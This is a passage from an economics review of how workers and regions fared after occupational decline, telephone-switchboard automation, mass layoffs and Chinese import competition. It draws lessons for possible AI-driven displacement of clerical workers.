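As in the event studies, the argument fails if the comparison group was also harmed. This could affect the 2% estimate more than the 5% one, since people leaving a declining occupation compete mostly with workers in similar ones. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that demand may have fallen a little in some comparison occupations, and they tried different cutoffs for what counts as a decline. They also point out that pay in Sweden rose over these years for every group by age, sex and education. That makes widespread harm to the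 comparison group unlikely, but it doesn't show whether pay would have risen more without the extra competition. The upper bound seems sound for Sweden's gradual declines, but it would be much less reliable if several related occupations were hit at once, because spillovers to neighbouring occupations could be large.

#### Time to adjust

An occupation that loses 25% of its jobs over 30 years shrinks by just under 1% a year, which ordinary turnover can easily cover. Middle-aged Swedes in declining occupations retired slightly earlier than others, and many of the rest changed jobs without interruption. For every 10% by which employment in an occupation fell behind, the share of its 1985 workers who were still in it in 2013 was 7% to 10% lower. These departures probably also supported the pay of those who stayed.

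Unemployment accounted for about a third of the employment that workers lost, and retraining for just under a tenth. Swedish governments spend heavily on retraining, and Edin and colleagues cite evidence that the programmes raise earnings, so they may have reduced the losses. But retraining can't fully explain why average losses were modest, since an earlier version of the research found similar losses in the United States, though with less precise data. Losses in Sweden were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008, when fewer employers were hiring.

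Swedish data show that when demand for an occupation falls, its lowest-paid workers lose more than its highest-paid. Simple models of occupational choice, in which changing occupation is free, predict the reverse. Edin and colleagues explain the prediction with typists and cashiers. In these models, the worst typists must also be bad cashiers, or they would have become cashiers in the first place. The best typists may not all be good cashiers either, so they have the most to lose when demand for typists falls. The models fit the data better if people who would be good in the new occupation find a job there faster, and if employers displace some workers who then need time to find any job. Fan's main model is of the simple kind, so it may miss some of the harm to workers near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale.

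### American telephone operators

The occupations that Edin and colleagues studied declined slowly, but for most of the women who worked at American telephone switchboards, the change came in a few minutes. In the early 20th century, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. By 1920 operators made up about 2% of the female workforce, and about 4% of employed young white women born in the United States. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began to replace them with mechanical switches that callers worked themselves by turning a dial. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. In a typical smaller city, this moved every subscriber to dial service at once.

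In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) dated these cutovers from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on cities with up to 100,000 people. By 1940, 261 of these cities had had a cutover and more than 2,500 had not. AT&T mainly automated where its network had outgrown manual switching, so timing depended more on a city's size than on its job market. Similar towns could also change over years apart by chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in 1924, and Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, in 1939.

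#### Women already working as operators

To learn what happened to operators, Feigenbaum and Gross looked for them in the next census, ten years later. Most women changed their surname at marriage, so the usual methods of tracing people don't work. They instead used family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website, and traced 27,473 operators. They matched many of them with employed women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, then compared outcomes in cities with and without a cutover.

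| Outcome ten years later | Effect of a cutover on former operators |
|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | about 8 points less likely |
| Working at all, all ages | about 4 points less likely |
| Working at all, aged over 25 at the start | about 7 points less likely |
| In a different occupation or industry, if working | about 11 points more likely |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | about 10 points more likely |

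The 8-point fall means these operators were about a third less likely to stay in the job than operators elsewhere. For women over 25, leaving work altogether accounts for more than half of the lost operator jobs. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Older operators were also more likely to move away. They had the most invested in the occupation, which was one of the few open to women at the time that could become a career.

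The figures probably understate the harm. The census recorded no earnings until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the typical pay of women in each occupation, which misses any pay cut within an occupation. The census is also taken only every ten years, so it misses what happened in the first months after the job loss. According to a 1933 government report on 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less than before.

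#### Women who came later

After a cutover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80%, leaving far fewer of these jobs for young women reaching working age. Turnover had been as high as 40% a year, so many more women had entered work through these jobs than held one at any given time. Yet employment among young women did not measurably fall.

Among young women who worked, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.51 percentage points. The share working as waitresses rose by 0.81 points, as typists and secretaries by 0.52, as beauticians by 0.12 and as office-machine operators by 0.05, for a total gain of 1.50 points that almost exactly offset the loss. Clerical jobs paid about as well as operator jobs, but restaurant jobs paid less, and the typical pay of the occupations that young women held fell by about 1%.

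The estimated effect on employment is imprecise. A cutover raised the share of all young women in work by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, while the loss of operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points. At the usual 5% level, the data can't quite rule out that employment among young women fell by the full 0.66 points, but the offsetting growth in other occupations makes this unlikely. The working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), also reported that classified advertisements for those other occupations increased after cutovers.

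Feigenbaum and Gross found that the evidence did not fit well with other explanations, such as falling wages, young women pushing other groups out of work, or cheaper telephone service creating jobs. Most of the new secretarial jobs appeared in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so they conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

#### If the other jobs had shrunk too

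Office work was expanding quickly at the time. About 20% of American women in non-farm jobs did white-collar work in 1900, and nearly 50% did by 1950. Typists and secretaries averaged 11.6% of employed young women in the cities studied, four times the share of operators. If a machine had also cut typing and secretarial jobs by 10%, another 1.2% of employed young women would have needed different work, raising the total from 1.5% to about 2.7%. Typing and secretarial work would then have added to the job losses, instead of absorbing a third of the original loss as it did.

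Restaurants might have hired more of them, at lower pay. Or employers might have created other jobs for workers with a high-school education, good handwriting and a pleasant manner, though they would have had less reason to create secretarial jobs if a machine could do the typing.

Feigenbaum and Gross have some direct evidence on this, because some cities lacked growing alternatives for young women. The loss of operator jobs appears to have outweighed the growth of other work in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing and in those where the Depression had weakened demand. These comparisons involve small groups of cities that also differed in other ways. Still, they suggest that the smooth adjustment elsewhere depended on growth in similar jobs and was not automatic.

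### What separates large losses from small ones

| Workers | How demand fell | Similar work | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced routine workers, Sweden (Yakymovych) | Suddenly, at one workplace | Hard to find | A year's pay more than other displaced workers |
| Displaced from skill-remote jobs, US (Macaluso) | Suddenly, at one employer | Scarce in the city | 17.7% more than other displaced workers |
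| All workers in declining occupations, Sweden (Edin and colleagues) | Over about three decades | Mostly available | 2–5% of earnings, or 8–11% for the lowest-paid |
| Operators over 25 (Feigenbaum and Gross) | Within minutes, after years of preparation | Growing | 7 points less likely to be working |
| Young women who came later (Feigenbaum and Gross) | Before they started work | Growing | No measurable loss of employment |

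The two studies of Sweden cover overlapping years, so comparing them suggests that suddenness matters a great deal. But they follow different groups of workers. Routine occupations are not always declining, and workers whose workplace closes lose more than just their occupation, including seniority and a job that suited them. The difference between the studies' results therefore overstates the effect of suddenness alone.

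The older operators ended up worse off even though clerical work was growing. Growth in similar jobs mainly helped women who had not yet chosen an occupation, so a high employment rate among young people is poor evidence that displaced workers are coping. An older worker needs a job that uses what she already knows, with an employer willing to hire someone her age.

Local alternatives have the smallest measured effect of the three, probably because of the cases available to study. Macaluso compares workers with more and fewer similar jobs nearby, but in neither group had most of the related occupations stopped hiring at once. Fast adoption of AI across office work could suddenly reduce demand for clerks and remove those alternatives at the same time. Displaced clerks would then be in the position of the older operators, but without growing typing pools as an alternative, and school leavers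 would be in the position of young women in the Depression-hit cities. This could be avoided if employers found new uses for office skills faster than they automated the old ones.

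## What a mass layoff does to other workers in the region

When a large employer cuts jobs, other firms nearby may shrink too, or they may benefit by attracting experienced applicants they couldn't attract before. Researchers have found both effects, in different places and after layoffs of different sizes.

### Very large plants in West Germany

Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, used West German social security records from 1975 to 2008, which cover about 80% of workers. They identified 62 layoffs between 1981 and 2004 in which a plant cut at least 500 jobs from one year to the next and stayed smaller for at least two years. They included only tradable-sector plants, which sell to national or world markets and so don't depend on local customers. The plants had 8,123 workers on average and paid about 27% more than a typical plant in the same district.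 The average layoff removed 1,702 jobs, or 1.9% of employment in the district, an area roughly the size of a US county.

Most of these layoffs happened in recessions and in declining industries, so the districts would probably have lost some jobs anyway. To allow for this, Gathmann and colleagues paired each district with another that had a similar mix of industries, ages and skills over the previous four years. They then ran an event study like the one Jacobson and colleagues had used for workers, but compared districts instead. Employment had grown by about 3% in both groups over the four years before the layoffs. Afterwards it stayed roughly flat in the control districts and kept falling in the districts with layoffs.

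| Loss relative to control districts | After four years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs in the district | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Jobs at other firms | 1.4% | 4% |
| Share of the district's loss that occurred at other firms | about 35% | about 55% |

The ten-year figures come from 55 of the layoffs and a method that accounts for trends in narrower industries. With that method, the four-year loss at other firms is about 2.5%, so losses grow less steeply after the fourth year than they appear to in the table.

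The timing is the best evidence that the layoff caused the other losses. Employment at other firms did no worse than in the control districts in the year of the layoff and started to fall behind only a year later. A hidden local slump would probably have hurt all the firms at once.

Regional wages didn't fall noticeably. The local unemployment rate rose by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with a 3.7% loss of jobs.

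These figures are from the 2017 draft. The published version, *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (2020), has the same conclusions, and the *Erratum* (2020) only moved the appendix to a separate file. *Regional employment and productivity effects from mass lay-offs* (Braakmann and Vermeulen, 2023) also gives 1.9% and 3.7% in its summary of the published article.

### Why neighbouring firms shrink

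Firms often gain from being near one another, an effect economists call agglomeration. Suppliers and customers are close by, employees pick up ideas from people at other firms, and a large local workforce makes it easier to find someone with the right skills. When a big employer shrinks, its neighbours lose some of these advantages and become less productive. Local businesses also lose sales because displaced workers spend less.

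If a mass layoff weakens agglomeration, the benefits firms get from being near each other, the losses should fall mainly on other tradable firms, especially those in similar industries. Lost spending should mainly hurt local services. After four years, other tradable firms had lost 3.5% of their jobs and local services 1.4%. Tradable firms in the plant's own broad industry lost 5%, about twice as much as tradable firms in other industries. Gathmann and colleagues therefore think agglomeration matters more than spending. Industries with close supply links to the plant's industry didn't lose significantly more jobs, so the losses are more likely to come from reduced sharing of ideas or workers than from lost orders.

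They also estimated a local multiplier, the number of service jobs lost for each job cut at the plant. Local services employed 54% of the district's workers, so a 1.4% fall there amounts to 0.76% of all jobs. Dividing by the 1.9% lost in the original layoff gives 0.4. This counts every lost service job as a result of the original cut, although other tradable firms were shrinking too. By the fourth year the tradable sector as a whole had lost 7.4% of its jobs, or about 3.4% of all jobs in the district. Dividing by that larger loss gives a multiplier of about 0.2.

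The corresponding number for agglomeration is 0.22, the percentage by which firms' productivity falls when local tradable employment falls by 1%. In the model that Gathmann and colleagues use, if wages don't change, a firm that becomes 0.47% less productive cuts its workforce by 1%. A 3.5% cut therefore implies a fall in productivity of about 1.6%, which is divided by the 7.4% fall in local tradable employment to get 0.22. The 0.47 is the share of production that depends on buildings, land and other capital a firm can't easily change. It comes from earlier American research, so the 0.22 is less certain than the job losses.

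### Who ends up without a job

When a district loses 3.7% of its jobs, employment among its workers can fall by much less, because some find jobs elsewhere. Gathmann and colleagues followed people who had worked in the district for the three years before the layoff, including those who later left. Four years after the layoff, these people were 1.8 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job in the district but 1 point more likely to have one elsewhere, so they were only 0.8 points less likely to be employed overall.

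The displaced workers seem to account for nearly all of that 0.8 points. They made up about 1.9% of the district's workers, and four years later their employment rate was still almost 40 points below the control group's, which comes to about 0.76 points across the district. So people working at other firms at the time of the layoff were, on average, hardly any less likely to be employed four years later, even though those firms had shrunk.

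Workers over 50 were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed after four years. Younger workers had no measurable loss because many of them moved to jobs in other districts, which older workers rarely did. Some older workers received generous severance pay or early-retirement packages, so part of their employment loss may have been voluntary.

Most of the job losses at other firms came from hiring fewer people. Over four years, the number of people who came into jobs in the district fell by 2.3% of its original employment. More than half of the missing arrivals would have come from jobs in other districts, and presumably most of them stayed where they were. The others, about 1% of original employment, would have come from unemployment or from outside the workforce, and the study doesn't show whether they found work somewhere else. Arrivals of people aged 16 to 25 fell most, by 5.4%.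 The finding that moving protects younger workers therefore applies to those who already had a job, and not necessarily to school leavers. *Cultural and public services as factors of city resilience* reports that closures and cuts at big factories in Canadian cities also slowed population growth, especially among the young.

### Places where other employers took people on

Vom Berge and Schmillen (2023), in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, also studied Germany, but found that other employers in the same municipality made up for about a quarter of the lost jobs within a year, mostly within a kilometre of the site. They linked employment records to the exact addresses of workplaces. In an earlier version, *Direct and indirect effects of mass layoffs* (2015), they had found no further harm to workers or workplaces near a closure.

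Part of the disagreement may come from when each team measured the effect. Gathmann and colleagues also found that employment at other firms rose slightly in the year of the layoff, before the losses began. If they had measured only that year, they might have concluded that the layoff did not reduce employment at other firms.

Gathmann and colleagues suggest that the size of the job cuts may explain the difference, since the earlier version of vom Berge and Schmillen's work covered much smaller cuts, and ordinary firms as well as dominant ones. Size relative to the local economy can't be the explanation, because somewhat larger relative shocks did less damage in Spain. In *Big plant closures and local employment*, Jofre-Monseny, Sánchez-Vidal and Viladecans-Marsal studied 45 factories that moved abroad between 2001 and 2006, with a median of 264 jobs lost. These closures removed about 3%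 of local employment on average, compared with 1.9% in Germany. For every ten jobs lost, local employment in the industry fell by only six or seven, because existing firms added about two jobs and new firms about one. They found no job losses in other industries, but warn that this may not hold for shocks that hit a large part of a local economy.

The type of plant probably matters more than its share of local jobs. The German plants paid far above the local rate and employed thousands of people, so neighbouring firms may have relied on them for trained staff and ideas in a way they wouldn't rely on a factory with 264 workers.

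The state of the economy probably matters too. Spain was growing by 3.1% a year, whereas 39% of the German layoffs happened around the 1993 recession. *The long-term effects of mass layoffs* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2022) looks at Italian factories that cut at least 100 jobs during the financial crisis. According to Braakmann and Vermeulen's summary, local employment in the factory's industry fell by 22% and had barely recovered eight years later, though the layoffs were much smaller than the German ones. But a weak economy doesn't always spread the damage. Vom Berge and Schmillen's 2015 version found no further harm, using data from 2009, when Germany was in recession.

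The damage a mass layoff does to nearby firms can fade so quickly with distance that an average over a whole region shows almost no effect. Laws (2020), in *Localised employment spillovers*, measured how far every firm in Britain was from layoffs of more than 1,000 people. Firms right beside the site lost about 7% of their jobs, and the effect halved with each kilometre, to about 3.5% at one kilometre and 0.2% at five. Job cuts at these firms continued for at least five years.

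Laws found the largest losses in shops and other local services, whereas Gathmann and colleagues found them in the tradable sector. This may be because a café near the factory gate loses its lunch customers while most cafés in the district lose few. Vom Berge and Schmillen found job gains within a kilometre of the layoff, the same distance at which Laws found heavy losses, so distance can't explain why some layoffs help neighbouring employers and others hurt them. The most obvious difference between Laws's study and Vom Berge and Schmillen's is the size of the layoff.

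French evidence suggests that even smaller layoffs can do lasting damage. Arquié and Grjebine (2024), in *Are Mass Layoffs Individually Costly But Socially Beneficial?*, studied factories that cut more than 250 jobs or 30% of their staff. Six years later, the local unemployment rate was 12% higher than in similar areas (for example, 11.2% rather than 10%). New factories didn't fill the gap, as they made up a smaller share of local manufacturing than elsewhere.

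### If offices in many regions cut jobs together

Moving away protected younger Germans because other districts were hiring. The German model assumes that each district is so small that people leaving it don't affect pay or employment elsewhere. Gathmann and colleagues concluded in an earlier version, *Spillover Effects in Local Labor Markets* (2014), that the spillovers were negative locally but not nationally. Neither the assumption nor the conclusion would hold if clerical work shrank in every city at once.

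The German figures give a rough idea of how much moving helped. If the extra 1 point of workers who found jobs in other districts had found none anywhere, the employment loss among the district's original workers would have been 1.8 points instead of 0.8. The 1.8 is too high because some of them would have taken worse jobs at home, but it also leaves out competition for the same openings from people displaced in other districts.

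Younger Germans were protected on average even though many of the layoffs happened in a recession, so an ordinary downturn doesn't seem to remove the option of moving. The American evidence is less encouraging. In *Locate Your Nearest Exit*, Foote, Grosz and Stevens found that migration, retirement and disability insurance together accounted for more than half of the fall in a local labour force after mass layoffs. Most of the rest came from people who had stopped working or looking for work. According to Braakmann and Vermeulen, people dropping out this way made up a larger part of the adjustment during the Great Recession, as one would expect if fewer places were hiring. Regions exposed to Chinese imports are a closer parallel to AI than a single layoff because many employers there shrank together, although other regions were still growing.

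Comparing districts, like comparing occupations, leaves out any change they all share. In the year of the layoff, the German control districts also lost 7% to 8% of their jobs in the same broad industries, and the estimates exclude that loss.

Layoffs caused by AI should also reduce local spending. The loss of spending per job cut would probably be smaller than at the German plants, whose workers were unusually well paid. It would also be harder to see. If one employer cuts 2,000 jobs, nearby cafés suffer, but if 200 offices cut ten jobs each, the same loss of spending is spread thinly across the city. How concentrated the loss is depends on where the AI-exposed jobs are.

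The agglomeration estimate is a poor guide to AI because it comes from a model in which firms become less productive whenever fewer people work nearby, whereas AI could make firms more productive while they employ fewer people. An insurer that automates its billing department also keeps selling policies and buying from suppliers, so its neighbours lose less business than if it had moved abroad. It stops training billing clerks whom other firms might hire later, but that matters little if those firms need fewer clerks too.

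Direct evidence on layoffs in office-based industries is scarce. Using a database of large job cuts in seven European countries between 2007 and 2018, Braakmann and Vermeulen found that a mass layoff reduced regional employment by 2% to 6%, depending on the size threshold for a mass layoff. Factory relocations led to the largest job losses, but layoffs in business services, the category closest to office work, reduced output per worker the most. Those layoffs had many causes, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when firms cut staff because software has taken over their work.

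It is also unclear whether wages would hold up as they did in Germany. Gathmann and colleagues suggest that either enough workers left the region, or never came, to prevent an oversupply, or employers couldn't easily cut pay. If wages held up because workers could go elsewhere, a shock to several related occupations at once would remove that option and wages would fall, as they do in Fan's model. If collective agreements kept wages up, they might do so again, but more of the lost demand would become unemployment. School leavers and workers over 50 would probably bear most of that, because school leavers have no job to keep and workers over 50 rarely move.

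## What import competition did to places and to workers

A mass layoff usually involves one employer, but import competition can shrink many employers in a town at the same time. Annual US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, both in 2007 dollars, while the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that the losses stayed mostly in the places where the factories had been. Most economists had expected workers to move to other industries and regions quickly enough to spread the losses thinly across the country.

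### A town's exposure to imports

Autor and colleagues compared 722 commuting zones, which together cover the mainland United States. They calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports as

exposure(i) = Σ [L(i, j) / L(i)] × [ΔM(j) / L(j)]

L(i, j) is the number of workers in industry j in place i, L(i) is the total number of workers there, L(j) is the number of workers in industry j nationwide, and ΔM(j) is the growth in US imports from China in that industry. The first fraction is the industry's share of local jobs, and the second is import growth per American worker in the industry. The sum runs over all manufacturing industries.

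Suppose two towns each have 10,000 workers, 2,000 of them in factories. Imports from China grow by $21,000 per American worker in the furniture industry and by $1,000 per American worker in the food industry.

| | Furniture workers | Food workers | Exposure per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 × $21,000 + 0.10 × $1,000 = $2,200 |
| Town B | 500 | 1,500 | 0.05 × $21,000 + 0.15 × $1,000 = $1,200 |

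These totals are close to real ones. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure grew by about $1,120 per worker in a zone at the 25th percentile and $2,180 in a zone at the 75th. The towns have equally large factory sectors and differ only in what the factories make. Autor and colleagues likewise held the manufacturing share constant, because otherwise their measure would partly reflect the general decline of American manufacturing.

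Imports can also rise because American demand rises. During a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture, so imports rise while American furniture factories hire, and import competition looks less harmful than it is. To correct for this, Autor and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that is related to US imports but should be unrelated to American demand. In place of the growth in US imports in each industry, they used the growth in imports from China in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sales also rose there, the likely cause is cheaper production in China. The instrument also uses local employment from ten years earlier, in case firms had already cut jobs in anticipation of the competition. With the instrument, the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs is three and a half times as large as without it.

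### Jobs, wages and benefits

The main estimates give the effect of an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade, which is the difference in exposure between the two towns. The last column applies these estimates to Town A, assuming it has 14,000 working-age residents.

| Residents of working age | Effect on their share | People in Town A |
|---|---|---|
| Working in manufacturing | −0.60 points | −83 |
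| Working in other sectors | −0.18 points | −25 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 points | +31 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points | +77 |

The fall in employment in other sectors is too small to distinguish from zero, but those sectors did not absorb the lost factory jobs. Nearly three-quarters of the people who were no longer working had stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate reflects only a small part of the lost employment. About one in ten went onto federal disability insurance. Employment fell by 1.11 percentage points among people with no education beyond high school and by 0.42 points among everyone else.

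Few people seem to have left the exposed zones. The estimated effect on population is almost exactly zero, but it is so imprecise that more than 200 people could have left Town A. A better reason to doubt a large exodus, given by Autor and colleagues, is that the rise in the number of people out of work accounts for nearly all the missing jobs.

Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8%, with the fall occurring outside manufacturing. Average factory pay hardly changed, perhaps because firms dismissed their lowest-paid workers first, which raises the average for those who remain. In shops, schools and offices, pay fell by 0.76% for workers both with and without a college education. Autor and colleagues suggest that this happened because people spent less on local services and more former factory workers competed for local jobs. Import competition thus also affected workers whose own jobs did not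 compete with Chinese imports. In Germany, Gathmann and colleagues had found no noticeable fall in regional wages after very large layoffs.

Wage and salary income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, and government benefits rose by $58 per resident. Working-age people make up about two-thirds of the population, so the extra benefits come to roughly $90 per working-age adult, or a sixth of the lost pay. Only 23 cents of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. Disability insurance accounted for $8.40, and most of the rest came from medical and retirement programmes.

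### Losses that outlasted the shock

The first study ended in 2007, when Chinese exports were still growing fast. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extended the analysis to 2019, by which time the shock had levelled off. China's manufacturing exports grew 8.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's from 2001 to 2010, and slightly more slowly from 2010 to 2018.

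The exposed zones didn't recover when the shock stopped growing. Their factory employment kept falling relative to other zones, and their overall employment rates and income per person were still lower in 2019. Autor and colleagues estimate that import competition lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points over the whole period. A fall in the overall employment rate accounted for 86% of that loss. Only immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39 moved away in measurable numbers.

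Losses were larger in zones that had fewer college graduates or depended on a narrow set of industries. Industries that are growing nationally find few of the workers they need in a town with few graduates. When a town's main industry shrinks, the town may also lose the benefits that firms get from being near each other, as German districts did after very large layoffs.

Brazil cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s, and a 2017 study by Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak found that regions whose industries lost the most protection kept falling further behind. The effect on earnings in formal jobs was about three times as large after 20 years as after ten. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute this growth to firms gradually investing less in these regions and to weaker agglomeration effects. Workers who wait for conditions in such a region to improve may find that they get worse.

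Other local shocks in the United States also left lasting damage. Employment rates in coal-mining regions were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, and the places hit hardest by the 2007–09 recession still had lower employment rates ten years after it ended. The losses from Chinese imports were unusually large by comparison, but not unusually persistent.

### What happened to the workers

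Data on places can't show what happened to individuals, because the people in a place change. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) used Social Security records to follow about 508,000 Americans with steady jobs, of whom about 106,000 worked in manufacturing in 1991. It classified each person by their 1991 industry, whatever they did later. Otherwise, a worker who moved from furniture to healthcare would count as unexposed, and the comparison would miss the losses of those who left.

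"Trade Adjustment: Worker-Level Evidence" measured exposure as the growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 as a percentage of American spending on the industry's products in 1991. It added up each worker's earnings from 1992 to 2007 and divided the total by the worker's average yearly pay before the shock. Each additional percentage point of exposure lowered total earnings by 6.86% of a year's pay. Among manufacturing workers, one at the 75th percentile of exposure had 6.68 points more exposure than one at the 25th, and so lost 6.68 × 6.86, or about 46%, of a year's pay relative to the less exposed worker.

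The average manufacturing worker earned about 18 times their initial annual pay over those 16 years, so the loss is about 2.5% of total earnings. That is far smaller than the losses in event studies of displaced workers but similar to those Edin and colleagues found in declining Swedish occupations, probably because both averages include many workers who were never displaced.

Workers who started on high pay lost little of their earnings. Many changed employer, and those who did were more likely to leave manufacturing than low-paid workers who did the same. Low-paid workers lost much more, and they moved mainly to other manufacturing industries, where Chinese imports reached them again. Their experience is probably the closest in the trade research to a shock that hits several related occupations at once, because the jobs they were qualified for and moved into were disappearing too.

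The 46% is only the extra loss from starting in an exposed industry. It leaves out any fall in pay that workers in less exposed industries also experienced.

In a 2019 study of Denmark, Sharon Traiberman estimated the cost of changing occupation and found that differences between occupations explain more of how workers fared under import competition than differences between industries do. A machinist and a bookkeeper at the same factory face the same imports, but if the factory closes, the bookkeeper can do much the same job at a hospital, while the machinist may have to learn a new occupation.

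### Places that recovered with different people

The exposed zones had seemed stuck, but years later employment in them began to grow quickly. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) combined payroll, tax and census records from 43 states to see who got the new jobs. The table shows the effect of being one standard deviation more exposed than average, per 100 working-age people living in the zone in 2000.

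| Effect relative to less exposed zones | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019 the exposed zones had gained more jobs than other zones since 2000, yet a smaller share of their residents was working. An example shows how both can be true. If a town has 10,000 adults of working age and 7,000 jobs, its employment rate is 70%. Autor and colleagues estimate that greater exposure eventually added about 2.1 jobs per 100 initial residents and about 5% to the working-age population. The town would then have 7,211 jobs for 10,500 adults, and an employment rate of 68.7%. (The estimates for 2019 are imprecise. The standard error is 1.0 for all jobs and 0.6 for the employment rate, so the fall in the employment rate is not significant at the usual 5%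 level.)

College graduates accounted for about 90% of the net gain in jobs, and women for almost three-quarters. Many of the new workers were children in 2000, and others were immigrants taking their first American job. Employment grew among Hispanic and Asian workers, while employment of white and Black Americans without degrees was still lower than in less exposed zones. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and many of the others were in shops and restaurants. All the net growth was in industries that pay less than average for workers of the same ability.

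The people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 got few of these jobs. For every 1,000 of them who were still of working age in 2019, greater exposure meant that

- 12 fewer were in local manufacturing,
- 16 fewer were working in another commuting zone, and
- 25 more were working in other local industries.

Their overall employment rate had therefore nearly caught up, with about three fewer in work per 1,000. But the 25 per 1,000 who moved into other local industries made up a tiny part of the job growth there. Manufacturing employed about 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, so these workers filled only about 0.26 jobs per 100 residents, compared with the 3.5 that the zones gained. Many who stayed in work also did worse. Workers who started in the bottom or middle third of earnings were less likely to reach the top third, and this was true of middle earners even when they stayed in local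 manufacturing.

Most of the long-run fall in factory jobs came from young people who never entered the industry, especially white men without degrees. Similarly, as telephone operator jobs declined in the United States, new generations found other work, while many older operators left employment. Total employment would look healthy in both cases. If AI displaces clerks, a city could return to its old employment level within a decade or two by hiring nurses and teachers, while the displaced clerks remain worse off.

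The fall in moves to other places is puzzling, because standard models predict that workers leave a declining area. Autor and colleagues suggest that lower house prices may have encouraged people to stay, and that pensions and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, may have supported local hospitals and clinics as former factory workers aged. They present both as ideas for further research. The second would help explain why so much of the recovery was in healthcare.

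### Objections to the estimates

All these studies measure relative effects, so they don't show how many jobs the whole country lost. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that many people have mistaken the research for a measure of the overall impact of trade with China, partly because of questionable claims in the papers themselves.

The 2013 study partly encouraged that reading. Autor and colleagues calculated that, if the relative effects also held for the country as a whole, imports from China explained 44% of the fall in the manufacturing share between 1990 and 2007. When they more cautiously counted only the import growth that came from changes in China, they got 21%, or about 1.5 million jobs. They justified these calculations by noting that US exports to China grew far less than imports, so the country gained few export jobs to offset the losses. That is a reasonable argument that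 the country lost some factory jobs, but it doesn't establish how many.

Bertrand (2021), commenting on the follow-up study, questioned how much of the overall decline in manufacturing the China shock could explain, but added that this did not weaken the evidence on the worst-affected communities. That seems right, because the evidence for local damage is much stronger than the evidence for any national total.

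Consumers in every town also gained from cheaper goods, and models of the whole economy generally estimate a small net gain for the United States. Hanson, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, told Brookings that nothing in it challenges the idea that free trade raises GDP. But the income losses were concentrated in particular places. Autor and colleagues used high estimates of the gains from lower prices and still found that a substantial number of commuting zones became poorer in absolute terms. They also found that the standard models produce only a quarter of the regional variation in income seen in the data, so those models probably understate how unequal the effects were.

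Some exposed places did well. San Jose was among the large commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports because it made computer hardware, but it gained so many well-paid jobs in other sectors that Autor and colleagues left it out of their 2025 study as an outlier. They also report that job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China, and that some Japanese regions gained jobs because their firms imported cheap Chinese parts and expanded exports. The harm therefore depended on what else a place could sell. In the average exposed American zone, service jobs grew late and paid less, though leaving out San Jose makes that average look somewhat worse than it was.

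A more technical objection is that the instrument may be weak or may pick up something other than Chinese competition. Weakness is not a serious problem, because imports to the other rich countries predict US imports well. The coefficient is about seven times its standard error. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Autor and colleagues tested or discussed three of them in 2013:

- **Shared demand.** If rich countries bought more of the same goods at the same time, the instrument would still contain demand, which would make imports look less harmful than they were. Without the computer industry, the most likely case, the estimated effect on manufacturing jobs rises from −0.60 to −0.68. Without steel, glass and cement, which housing booms affect, it is −0.57.
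- **Weak American productivity.** If American factories fell behind, all rich countries would have bought more from China. But productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by about 8.0% a year between 1998 and 2007, compared with 3.9% in the United States.
- **Shared technology.** Automation may have hurt the same labour-intensive industries in every rich country and opened the way for imports. Autor and colleagues controlled for the share of jobs in routine occupations, and the effect of imports remained.

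Zones that faced more Chinese competition after 1990 had done better than others on factory jobs in the 1970s, and in the 1980s the difference was small and uncertain. A long-running decline is therefore an unlikely explanation for their later losses. It is harder to rule out that new technology arrived in the same industries at the same time, but a zone's exposure to imports was almost uncorrelated with its exposure to computers.

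### From factory towns to offices

Import competition hit particular industries, so its effects were less concentrated by occupation than those of AI, which affects work done in nearly every industry. A factory bookkeeper could escape the trade shock by moving to a hospital, but a clerk displaced by AI gains little by changing industry if hospitals, banks and wholesalers are all automating the same work. She has to change occupation, which Traiberman found so costly.

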